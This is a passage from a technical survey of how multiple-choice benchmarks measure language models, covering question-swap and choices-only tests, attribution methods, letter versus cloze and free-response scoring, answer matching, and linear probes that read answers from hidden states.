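Even if the model did use the question, a right answer to this item is weak evidence that it knows what plants take in. A right answer multiplies the odds that a model knows a fact by the probability of answering correctly with the knowledge, divided by the probability without it. This factor is about 1/0.25 = 4 if a model without the knowledge would guess evenly among four options, but only about 1/0.9 = 1.1 if it would still be right 90% of the time. The choices-only probability only roughly estimates the probability without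 the knowledge, because a model may also use relevant knowledge when it answers without the question. The removal test is therefore better than the swap test for judging how much evidence an item provides, though the swap test better shows whether the model uses the question.

### Tracing the question's influence inside the model

Someone with access to the model's internals can examine the run on the original prompt. One method, gradient-times-input attribution, estimates how much each token contributed to the output. Let e_t be the vector with which token t enters the model, and let ℓ_c and ℓ_r be the logits of the chosen letter and a rival. The token's score is

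A_t = e_t · ∂(ℓ_c − ℓ_r)/∂e_t

The derivative measures how the gap between the two letters' logits responds to a tiny change in the token's vector. If the gap changed linearly with the vector, A_t would be how much the gap shrinks when the vector is set to zero. The evaluator can sum the scores over the question's tokens and compare the total with the total for the options. Logits are a better target than the log-probability of the chosen letter, which barely responds to small changes once the probability is close to one.

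*ABLE* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this formula to 1,200 multiple-choice questions, measuring how each question token affected the log-probability of every option's text. The paper did this to map similarities among 239 models and did not use the scores to look for shortcuts.

Credit is hard to divide between the question and the options because a model that answers properly has to compare the two. Suppose the gap between the letters were q × o, where q is a number from the question and o is a number from the options. If q = 2 and o = 3, the gap is 6. Gradient-times-input gives a score of 6 to the question and another 6 to the options, although neither has any effect without the other. A high score for the options is therefore normal even in a model that takes no shortcuts. A score close to zero for the question is more suspicious, but it needs to be confirmed with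 an intervention.

Attention blocking is one such intervention. The experimenter sets attention from later tokens to the question's tokens to zero and checks whether the answer changes. Blocking only the final token leaves an indirect route open, because the options come after the question and their vectors can already contain information from it. The model could still use the right-or-wrong marks that Wong and colleagues found at the ends of the options and give the same answer, even though that answer depended on the question. Blocking all later tokens in every layer keeps any information in the question from reaching the answer. This amounts to the choices-only test with every token kept in its original position, and it has the same weakness when the options alone are sufficient.

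Activation patching avoids this weakness by using a conflicting question. In the gas example, the experimenter would store the vectors at the tokens of the balloon question and insert them at the tokens of the photosynthesis question. Before the first layer, this is the same as swapping the text. Repeating the patch at each layer shows up to which layer the later tokens still draw on the question. Once the patch no longer changes the answer from carbon dioxide to helium, the information that determines the answer has already reached the other tokens. The two questions must have the same number of tokens, or the experimenter has to decide which vectors correspond. Balepur and Rudinger's pairs would be a good source of questions for this test.

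The choices-only studies described above used only inputs and outputs, so they do not measure how well these three internal methods separate the question from the options. The closest evidence on how often attribution explains a wrong answer comes from other kinds of test. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the failures of small Qwen3 models on benchmarks for following instructions, mathematics, coding and long tasks with software tools. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led to a correct reply. They then used a refined method related to gradient-times-input to explain why the model preferred the wrong token.

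They found a usable pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. In a closer analysis of 57 such cases, the scores of the input tokens explained 34, or about 60%. Two annotators judged whether a pattern of scores counted as an explanation, and they agreed on only 47% to 71% of the cases before discussing their criteria. Plain gradients were less reliable than the refined method. When a model used a comma despite being told not to, the gradients pointed mainly to irrelevant words such as "Japan", while the refined method pointed to the instruction.

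Multiple-choice questions would remove the largest obstacle Tan and colleagues faced, because the chosen letter and the correct letter already form a pair. But their success rate can't be applied to these questions, since none of their benchmarks used lettered options.

When only a model's outputs are available, the question swap is the most useful of these tests. It also works for models that reason before answering, because it needs only the final letter. The internal methods are harder to apply to these models because their reasoning often restates the question, so blocking attention to the original wording would leave a copy of it in place.

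## Comparing letter answers with other ways of answering

The tests in the last section varied the prompt but still had the model answer with a letter. To measure how much the format itself adds to a score, an evaluator has to ask the same questions and have the model answer them in a different way.

Suppose the same model answers the same n items in two formats. It gets x items right only when it picks a letter, and y items right only when it writes its own answer. Then

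change in score = (x − y)/n

share of changed verdicts = (x + y)/n

If a new answer format changes 20 of 100 items from correct to incorrect and another 20 from incorrect to correct, the score stays the same although 40 verdicts change. If a new format lowers every model's score by 15 points, the ranking of the models stays the same. That drop would change an estimate of how much a model can do, but it would not affect a choice between two models, which depends only on their order.

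### Letter probabilities and written replies

The simplest change is to keep the listed options but read the model's written reply instead of the letter probabilities. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two methods in models trained to follow instructions and found that the most probable letter often differed from the answer the model wrote, especially on sensitive questions that the model was likely to refuse. The letter probabilities also depended more on the prompt's format than the written replies did. *Look at the Text* (2024) found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt. The two methods were about equally robust only when they agreed, which happened with just one tested model, Mistral.

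Letter scoring can go wrong because it always returns an answer, even when the model is about to write something else. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) constructs an extreme case. Each prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The model then had to say how many of a hundred readers would get it right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was a letter, because the model began by answering the quoted question. The five numbers together had a median probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

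In a test of three Qwen3 models on 240 passages, these tiny probabilities did not distinguish questions that a reader answered correctly from those it got wrong, even though they look like a forecast when rescaled to sum to one. A correctly answered question had a higher forecast than an incorrectly answered one 49% of the time, where chance is 50%. This rose to 62% when the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about".

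The same check works for ordinary letter scoring. The evaluator adds up the raw probabilities before rescaling them:

option mass = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)

Guo and colleagues treat a median below 0.5 as a warning sign, but it doesn't prove failure. In another of their tests, the options had almost no probability mass, but the rescaled probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

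Written replies avoid this problem, but a program has to extract the answers from them. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and compared a pattern-matching program's verdicts with those of a judge model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tasks, pattern matching lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 23.8 points and its rank by about 18 places, but changed the scores of the four Gemma-3 models by no more than 0.3 points. Replies in which the program found no answer account for only half a point of Qwen's drop. The rest came from replies in which it found an answer but failed to match it to the reference. A small classifier trained on the judge's verdicts reproduced 97.7% of them on these tasks, compared with 88.8% for pattern matching.

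Some benchmarks score different models in different ways. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher-level mathematics, scores open-weight models by the probability of each option's text. It scores closed models by their written replies, because their probabilities are not accessible. A gap between an open and a closed model on this test may therefore come partly from the difference in scoring.

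### Letters against cloze scoring

Cloze scoring removes the letters and the list of options. Neither cloze scoring nor letter answering is better for every question. *Models Know Models Best* compared the two formats, without solved examples in the prompt, on 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The table shows average accuracy on six of the paper's eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Letter | Cloze | Difference |
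|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder part | 77.8% | 41.5% | +36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% | +29.7 |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% | −7.5 |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% | −36.4 |

Letter answers work better for exam questions, which often ask the model to compare the options. Cloze scoring works better when the task is to continue a text, which is close to what models do in training. Giving the model up to ten solved examples narrowed the gaps between formats but mostly did not close them. Switching formats could change the same model's MMLU and HellaSwag scores by more than 20 points each.

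The better format also varies between items within a benchmark, so the researchers trained a classifier to choose one for each item. Accuracy rose, but the gain is hard to interpret because the classifier receives the index of the answer along with the question and options, whereas an evaluator has to choose the format without looking at the answer key. If an item counted as right whenever either format gave the right answer, a model that guessed independently in both would score 1 − (3/4)² ≈ 44% on four-option questions.

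*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that removing the list of options matters more than removing the letters. The researchers tested 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters on about 89,000 questions. Another model rewrote each option as a full statement, and the statement to which the tested model assigned the highest probability counted as its answer. Accuracy rose slowly with model size on this task, but steeply when the models were prompted for an answer. Small models often did better with the statements, while large models did much better when prompted. In a control with 51 models, the researchers kept the options in the prompt but still used probabilities to select the answer, and accuracy then grew with size much as it did for prompted answers.

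Cloze scores also depend on how the right answer is worded. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930, using reference answers from texts of the period. On fill-in questions scored by probability, the chat version of Talkie, a model trained only on text up to 1930, got 37.4% and Qwen 2.5 72B got 10.8%. When models wrote their own answers, Talkie got 6.3 points out of 100 and the chat version of Qwen got 19.1. The researchers attribute modern models' low scores on the probability-scored questions to style, because these models can assign a higher probability to a modern-sounding wrong answer than to an authentic old one.

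The choice of format can reverse the apparent effect of a change to a model. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* measured the effects of storing a model's weights with fewer bits. On 2,000 items that pair a correct answer with an invented one, 4-bit storage raised the accuracy of SmolLM2-1.7B by 9.8 points under cloze scoring and lowered it by 13.6 under letter scoring. The drop under letter scoring was still 7.3 points after averaging over both orders of the options. Across eight models, all with fewer than two billion parameters, the changes in the two formats correlated at only 0.10, although measurement noise alone would have allowed about 0.77. Rotating the options through every position raised the correlation only to 0.13, so a preference for one position can't be the whole explanation.

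Model rankings can also reverse. Qian and colleagues compared six Norwegian models that differed only in their training text. The model trained on the MADLAD-400 corpus came first in a setup that used cloze scoring and last in one that used letters. The two rankings were largely opposite (Kendall's τ = −0.6). The setups also differed in how they normalised and averaged scores, so the format may not be the only cause. The researchers prefer cloze scoring for models of this size (2 billion parameters) and find that letters become more competitive from about 7 billion.

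### Computing an answer instead of selecting it

In all of these comparisons, the evaluator supplies the candidate answers in some form. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, removed them in one of two conditions, using 670 calculation problems from atmospheric science. The model either saw four options and returned a letter, or saw no options and had to write a program that computed the answer.

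| Model | Selecting | Selecting, corrected for guessing | Computing, within 5% | Computing, within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 53.0% | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 49.6% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 51.1% | 27.2% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 19.3% | 21.9% |

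The selection scores for DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen come from the original benchmark's publication. Ran and colleagues tested the other three models themselves in both conditions.

Models score at least 20 points higher when selecting an option than when computing a value, even after allowing for lucky guesses and the stricter grading of computed values. A computed value has to be nearly exact, whereas a model with a slightly wrong value can still recognise the right option. But accepting any value within 20% of the reference raised the computing scores by only about two to three points.

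Faulty answer keys explain more of the gap. The 670 problems come from 67 templates, and an audit found defects in 19 of them. A model that computes the true value gets no credit if the key is wrong, but a model that sees the options may still choose the one the key marks as correct. Removing the defective templates raised the computing scores by 6 to 18 points and the selection scores by 2 to 6, leaving a gap of 12 to 27 points. Ran and colleagues put the gap at 12 to 39 points, depending on the model and whether the defective problems are included.

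Having to write a working program could also lower the scores. On a separate set of 436 problems, models that can program did about equally well with code and with prose, so this requirement is unlikely to matter much for the stronger models. For the weakest models, the researchers treat the measured gap as an upper limit.

The ranking changed in one place. DeepSeek-V4-flash was 8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 at selecting answers and 6 points behind at computing them. Someone using the multiple-choice results to choose between them for such calculations would have picked the weaker model.

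### Lower scores with the same ranking

In a comparison on news questions, chatbots scored lower without answer options but ranked in the same order. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with web search about stories the BBC had just published. For one day's questions, they collected 850 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair given with five options and the other without. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70.2% to 71.1% without them, depending on which of three judge models graded the free answers. The judges all agreed on 94.7% of the items, and each judge's grades ranked the chatbots in the same order as the multiple-choice scores.

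Guessing explains only a small part of the drop. Correcting the 86.9% score for guessing among five options gives 83.6%, which is still more than 12 points above the free-response score. The unchanged ranking is also limited evidence that format doesn't affect how models compare, because the chatbots differed widely in ability, scoring from 69.0% to 95.6% on the main set of 2,100 multiple-choice questions. A format effect of a few points can change the order of two models with similar scores without moving either below a much weaker one.

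When the options were removed, the score of GPT-4o mini, the weakest chatbot, fell by 22 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell by only 11. Some of this difference comes from guessing, which adds more to a weaker model's score. With five options, it adds 10 points for a model that can answer half the questions without guessing and 2 points for one that can answer 90% of them.

*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (DatologyAI, 2026) found a larger drop in 27 models that answer questions about images. On AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, average accuracy fell from 77.6% with answer options to 40.5% without them. Models that scored above 80% with options generally lost less than weaker ones, but the best of them still lost nearly 35 points.

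### Changed verdicts in clinical cases

Options can also make a question harder. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven AI systems on real patient cases, most of them with X-rays or other images. Six cases appeared both with options and as open questions, giving 42 pairs of pass/fail verdicts. The verdict changed in 16 pairs, with ten answers failing with options and passing without them, and six doing the reverse. The systems passed 8 of the 42 multiple-choice versions and 12 of the 42 open ones, so the pass rate changed by less than 10 percentage points even though 38% of the verdicts changed.

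This is weaker evidence for a general effect than the number 42 suggests. Six of the ten changes in favour of open answers come from a single case about the cervical spine, which one system passed with options and all seven passed without them. In the other five cases, four verdicts changed in favour of open answers and six in favour of options. Each system also answered each version only once. The answers would probably have varied somewhat on repeats of the same version, so one can't tell how many of the 16 changes are due to the format.

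The grading also differed. To pass a multiple-choice case, a system had to choose the right option and reach it by sound reasoning, whereas an open answer passed if acting on it would have been acceptable care. The options were hard to choose between, because several of the wrong ones were answers that systems had given to the open versions. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases in the full set, most systems chose the same wrong option. If a model has low confidence in its first answer, including that answer among the options may raise its confidence.

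### How answer matching works

Open answers need a grader, and human experts are slow. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the tested model is given only the question and writes a reply. A second model, given the question, the reply and the reference answer, then decides whether the two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question. Comparing two answers is easier than deciding whether a reply is correct without a reference, as model-based graders often do.

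The researchers first tested the method on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answers reliably. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The problems also exist in a multiple-choice version, so Chandak and colleagues could apply several methods to the same model, Qwen2.5-7B:

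| Method | Agreement with the checked answers (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without a reference | 0.72 |
| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| Multiple choice with all options shown | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter grader with a reference answer did better than a 671-billion-parameter grader without one. In 85% of its errors, the ordinary multiple-choice test gave the model credit for a problem the model couldn't solve on its own.

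The fourth row shows that a score can be nearly correct even when many individual verdicts are wrong. When the model had to judge each option separately, its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But with both rates near one half, a π of 0.43 corresponds to agreement on only about 72% of the problems. The accuracies were close because the errors in the two directions happened to cancel out.

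Chandak and colleagues had people grade 800 replies that four models wrote in ordinary language to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Recent models used as graders agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. This doesn't test whether the reference answers are right, because both the people and the models graded by comparing each reply with the reference, and an error there would mislead both.

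With answer matching, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best model tested got about 60%. Some rankings also changed. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Gemma-3 27B fell considerably, while several chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic rose. The choice of matching model is unlikely to explain these shifts, because the rankings stayed stable when the researchers changed it.

Evaluating 17 models with answer matching cost no more than giving them the multiple-choice test, even with a large model as the matcher. Most of the cost comes from generating the replies, and models wrote longer replies when they saw options.

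The method might give a model credit for a vague answer or for several answers at once, and Chandak and colleagues did not test whether their matchers reject such answers. A correct answer that differs from the reference counts as wrong unless the evaluator lists every acceptable answer. The method also needs fairly recent models to do the matching, since older ones were poor at it.

### How models use the options when they reason

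In the longer replies that Chandak and colleagues examined, a model typically solved the question first and then looked for its answer in the list. If the answer wasn't there, the model tried again or checked each option in turn. The model can thus learn from the list that it has made a mistake, which an open question wouldn't reveal.

Ran and colleagues saw something similar in the atmospheric problems. When a model's program gave a badly wrong value, the model's multiple-choice reply often reached the same value and picked the nearest option. Some replies stated that the computed value wasn't among the options. A model that does this may still bind its chosen option to the right letter and use the question throughout, so neither Colors nor a choices-only test would detect the problem.

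To measure this, an evaluator can ask for a free answer first, then show the options and record both answers. The list helped on the items that go from wrong to right. On some of these, the free answer will show partial knowledge, such as an estimate of roughly the right size, so the evaluator has to read a sample of the replies before treating the whole gain as inflated.

### What options are good for

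Many multiple-choice questions make little sense without their options. One question in *Models Know Models Best* asks which item protects against chemical splashing, and the options are a compass, a hand lens, a microscope and safety goggles. "A lab coat" would be a reasonable free-response answer, but it doesn't match the reference answer, safety goggles. When Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions that were specific enough and had a single right answer, they removed more than half, and the rest were weighted towards science and mathematics. A free-response score on such a subset is therefore not comparable with a multiple-choice score on the full benchmark. To be compared, both formats have to use the same reduced set, which covers a narrower range of subjects.

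DatologyAI keeps the options for questions of the "which of the following" kind and scores them by permutation accuracy over all rotations.

Like the examinees Frary described, models can recognise answers they cannot produce. Underwood and colleagues took models' answers to questions about the past that had received less than half marks, and asked each model to choose between its own answer and the authentic one. The reasoning models chose the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They may have recognised genuine old prose by its style rather than its content, but that ability could also be useful to someone who wants a model to review drafts.

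## Reading the answer from hidden states with linear probes

Every format compared so far scores something the model outputs. A probe instead takes its answer from a vector inside the model, so that answer can differ from the output. If the probe is right more often than the model, the model's score may understate its knowledge.

### Earlier probes for truth and error

Researchers first built such probes for single statements. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled about 6,000 true and false sentences on six topics, such as the false sentence that hydrogen has atomic number 34. They trained a small non-linear classifier on a model's hidden states for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. When they asked OPT itself, with a few solved examples in the prompt, it averaged about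 54%, barely better than chance. The same kind of classifier also got 54% from the sentence vectors of BERT, an older and smaller model, so the wording of the sentences probably doesn't explain the higher accuracy with OPT and Llama 2.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a single direction that separates true statements from false ones. Their simplest probe subtracts one average from another:

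truth direction = mean vector of true statements − mean vector of false statements

In Llama 2 13B, true and false statements separated in one direction when they said that one number is larger than another, and in the opposite direction when they said that it is smaller. In Llama 2 70B, both kinds of statement separated along a common direction, which suggests that larger models represent truth more abstractly. This direction also isn't just a measure of how probable a sentence is. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives France the highest probability of any country, even though France makes the sentence false.

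Negation remains a good test of such probes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain factual statements in layers 4 to 10 got negated statements almost exactly backwards, a problem that disappeared in the middle layers. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) used a toy model to demonstrate one possible reason why a model trained to predict text would separate true from false. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, telling them apart from false ones improves the prediction of later text.

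In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict whether answers that models wrote themselves were right. They measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral 7B Instruct reached 0.85 at the token that completes the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital, and 0.71 at the end of the reply. The researchers then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. For some kinds of error, including questions the model mostly got wrong, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points. But probes rarely beat a simple score based on the output logits when tested on a dataset they weren't trained on.

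### Two probes on the same vector

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, applied the idea to lettered options. Each prompt asks for an answer in a fixed form and ends with a prefix such as "The correct answer is (". The researchers record the residual stream at the last token of this prefix. At every layer, they train a knowledge probe for the correct option and a prediction probe for the option the model goes on to output. For a question with k options, each probe turns the vector h into k scores:

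knowledge scores = W_Kᵀh + b_K

prediction scores = W_Pᵀh + b_P

The columns of W_K and W_P are directions in the residual stream, one for each option, and the b terms are constants. The option with the highest score is the probe's answer.

To avoid mistaking a letter preference for a gap, the researchers try 32 prompt formats on validation items, choose the one that spreads the model's answers most evenly over the options, and ask each question with the options in several orders. They keep the layers where the prediction probe is right more than 85% of the time on the validation items, then choose the ones with the most accurate knowledge probes. They report accuracy on separate test items.

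The knowledge-prediction gap is the disagreement between the knowledge probe and the model. Let p_K(i) be the probability that the knowledge probe gives to option i, and p_M(i) the probability that the model gives to it. Two measures compare them:

agreement = share of items on which p_K and p_M are highest for the same option

KL divergence = Σ p_M(i) ln[p_M(i)/p_K(i)], averaged over items

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, but it can be large even when the probe and the model choose the same option. Suppose the model gives 97% to the right option and 1% to each of the other three, while the probe gives 55% to the right option and 15% to each of the others. They choose the same option with a divergence of 0.47. If the model instead gives 40%, 30%, 15% and 15%, and the probe swaps the first two figures, they choose different options with a divergence of only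 0.03. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, divergence is lower on a set of algorithmic puzzles (0.23) than on MMLU's social sciences (0.47), although agreement is also lower on the puzzles (62% versus 90%). Agreement is therefore the better measure for finding questions on which the probe and the model choose differently.

### Where the probe beats the model

The table gives the accuracy of two models, the probe's advantage in percentage points, and their agreement. GSM8k contains school mathematics problems, here with four options, and BBH is a collection of difficult puzzles and language tasks. BBQ tests for social bias. About half of its questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the right option for those is "undetermined".

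| Question set | Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe's gain | Agreement | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 47.8% | +2.5 | 60.3% | 32.6% | +4.1 | 53.7% |
| BBH, algorithmic | 51.0% | +4.4 | 69.6% | 45.1% | +5.5 | 62.1% |
| BBH, language | 61.1% | +5.1 | 69.8% | 59.6% | +3.9 | 73.9% |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 78.5% | 58.6% | +3.4 | 77.9% |
| MMLU, social sciences | 78.8% | +0.2 | 95.9% | 74.0% | −0.6 | 90.5% |
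| MMLU, STEM | 65.2% | +0.2 | 89.7% | 54.7% | +0.2 | 91.1% |
| ARC, harder part | 90.9% | 0.0 | 98.5% | 85.0% | +0.2 | 98.0% |
| PubMedQA | 72.3% | −0.3 | 89.8% | 75.7% | 0.0 | 96.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | +21.3 | 61.8% | 56.7% | +19.6 | 62.1% |
| BBQ, age | 83.2% | +9.3 | 84.0% | 59.9% | +29.3 | 59.2% |
| BBQ, religion | 79.6% | +0.7 | 98.5% | 67.6% | +10.6 | 79.1% |

The probe's median gain is 2.5 points for Qwen and 3.9 for Llama. On the social sciences, STEM, ARC and PubMedQA, the probe improves on the model by no more than a point. Most of these test knowledge, so the probe adds almost nothing to the letter score for someone estimating what a model knows about biology or medicine. The large gains come from TruthfulQA and BBQ.

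Park and colleagues suggest that on these two tests models are biased toward giving a definite answer even when they should decline. Llama picked "undetermined" on only 13% to 27% of the BBQ questions, while the knowledge probes picked it on 38% to 51%. For mathematics and puzzles, the researchers suggest that models trained to write out their steps make poor use of their internal states when they have to answer immediately. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and a probe trained on BBQ's answer key could simply learn that "undetermined" is often right.

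Low agreement doesn't by itself mean that the model has knowledge it fails to use. Let a be the share of items that only the probe gets right, b the share that only the model gets right, and c the share on which they choose different wrong options. Then

probe's gain = a − b

1 − agreement = a + b + c

On TruthfulQA, the probe is 21.3 percentage points more accurate than Qwen's own answers, and the two disagree on 38.2% of items. The probe must therefore be right where the model is wrong on between 21.3% and about 29.8% of items. On GSM8k, they agree about as rarely, but the probe is only 2.5 points more accurate, so that share could be anywhere from 2.5% to 21.1%. The probe and the model may mostly be making different mistakes there. Both also score far below the 91.6% that Qwen gets on GSM8k when it writes its own answer without options.

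### A gap that one number can close

A probe can beat a model's answers even when the right answer is present in the model's output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, but the model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.96 on forms of argument absent from its training data.

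The researchers then subtracted the logit of "no" from the logit of "yes". The difference was positive on every item, so the model always answered yes, but it was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones (AUC 0.89). Moving the threshold from zero to a value fitted on other forms of argument raised accuracy to 81%. Including four solved examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the logit difference. Probes had a larger advantage in a task about following short paths on a grid (0.70 against 0.59), so a misplaced threshold doesn't explain every gap between probes and answers.

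A similar correction might work on BBQ. Choosing a prompt format with balanced letters does not remove a reluctance to pick "undetermined", because the reluctance follows the option's text, whichever letter labels it. An evaluator could fit a constant on separate questions, add it to the logit of the letter that labels "undetermined", and see how much of the probe's 29-point advantage is left. Park and colleagues compared their method with two other ways of intervening on a model, but not with this correction.

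### Directions nearly at right angles

The columns of W_K and the columns of W_P each span a small subspace of the residual stream. Adding the same vector to every column changes all the scores equally and doesn't affect the answer, so Park and colleagues first subtract the average column. With four options, each subspace then has at most three dimensions. To compare the subspaces, they find the pair of directions, one from each, with the smallest angle between them, then repeat the search among directions perpendicular to those already found. The average of these angles, called principal angles, is 0° for identical subspaces and 90° for perpendicular ones.

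On the three question sets with the lowest agreement, the average angle was roughly 60° to 80° in the middle layers and rose to nearly 90° in the late layers. The researchers conclude that the model represents the correct answer and its own choice along separate directions, most clearly in the late layers, where it produces its output.

A right angle is less remarkable than it sounds, because two random subspaces of this size in a space of about 4,000 dimensions are on average 88.7° apart. It also doesn't mean that the two sets of scores are unrelated. Suppose one probe reads the first coordinate of a two-dimensional vector and the other reads the second. Their directions are perpendicular, but if the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9 across questions, so do the probes' scores. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, allow for this by weighting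 the comparison with the covariance matrix Σ of the hidden states:

weighted cosine = w_AᵀΣw_B / √[(w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B)]

For truth probes in Llama 3.3 70B, the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe worked on another dataset, and the weighted cosine explained 98%. Park and colleagues' own second measure is consistent with this. It rates how similarly the two subspaces arrange the same questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.4 to 0.8, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. The two signals are therefore partly related even where the angle is close to 90°.

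Across eight of the question sets, a larger angle went with lower agreement. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama, with only one neighbouring pair out of order. For Qwen it was 0.619, which is not statistically significant with eight points (p = 0.106). The training labels should produce some correlation. On ARC, Qwen answers correctly 91% of the time, so its two probes are trained on almost the same labels and should end up with similar directions. On TruthfulQA, their labels differ on about 40% of the items. So the angle may partly result from the model's errors rather than cause them.

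### Editing the prediction

To test whether the gap can be closed from inside, Park and colleagues designed an edit called KAPPA (Knowledge-Aligned Prediction through Projection-based Adjustment). It looks for the smallest change to h that makes the prediction scores equal the knowledge scores:

minimise ‖h′ − h‖² subject to W_Pᵀh′ + b_P = W_Kᵀh + b_K

Write t for the target W_Kᵀh + b_K − b_P, so that the constraint becomes W_Pᵀh′ = t. With a vector λ of Lagrange multipliers, the quantity to minimise is ‖h′ − h‖² + λᵀ(W_Pᵀh′ − t). Setting its derivative with respect to h′ to zero gives

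h′ = h − ½W_Pλ

Substituting this into the constraint gives λ = 2(W_PᵀW_P)⁻¹(W_Pᵀh − t), and therefore

h′ = h + W_P(W_PᵀW_P)⁻¹(t − W_Pᵀh)

For a two-dimensional example, let h = (1, 2), with (1, 0) as the prediction direction, (0, 1) as the knowledge direction, and no constants. The prediction score is 1, and the knowledge score is 2, which is the target. W_PᵀW_P is 1, so h′ = (1, 2) + (1, 0) × (2 − 1) = (2, 2). The edit raises the prediction score to 2 and leaves the knowledge score at 2. If the two directions were not perpendicular, the edit would change the knowledge score too.

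The experiments used a much stronger edit, multiplying the knowledge scores by 30 before setting the target when editing one layer, and by 10 when editing three or six. With a factor of 30, the example would give (60, 2). This goes well beyond aligning the two signals and is closer to imposing the probe's answer on the model.

The next table shows accuracy before and after editing six layers, with the knowledge probe's accuracy for comparison.

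| Question set | Qwen 2.5 7B | Edited | Probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Edited | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k | 47.8% | 49.2% | 50.3% | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| BBH, algorithmic | 51.0% | 53.6% | 55.4% | 45.1% | 50.1% | 50.7% |
| BBH, language | 61.1% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 59.6% | 60.2% | 63.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| BBQ, age | 83.2% | 85.5% | 92.5% | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
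| BBQ, religion | 79.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% | 67.6% | 68.8% | 78.1% |

On TruthfulQA, the edit closed 86% of the accuracy gap between the model and the probe for Llama, but only 25% for Qwen. The best number of layers to edit also varied. On BBQ's religion questions, editing three of Llama's layers raised accuracy to 76.5%, while editing six barely helped. On MMLU's social sciences questions, where the probe was no more accurate than the model, editing six layers lowered Llama's accuracy from 74.0% to 70.5%.

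These results are good evidence that the prediction directions affect the output. Later layers have to turn the edit into a letter, since the prediction subspace at the edited layer was still 65° to 70° from the letters' unembedding vectors, too far for the edit to work simply by adding to the letters' logits. This fits the earlier evidence that models choose an option before they attach its label. But the edit passes on whatever the knowledge probe outputs, including anything the probe learned from its training labels.

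### Model size

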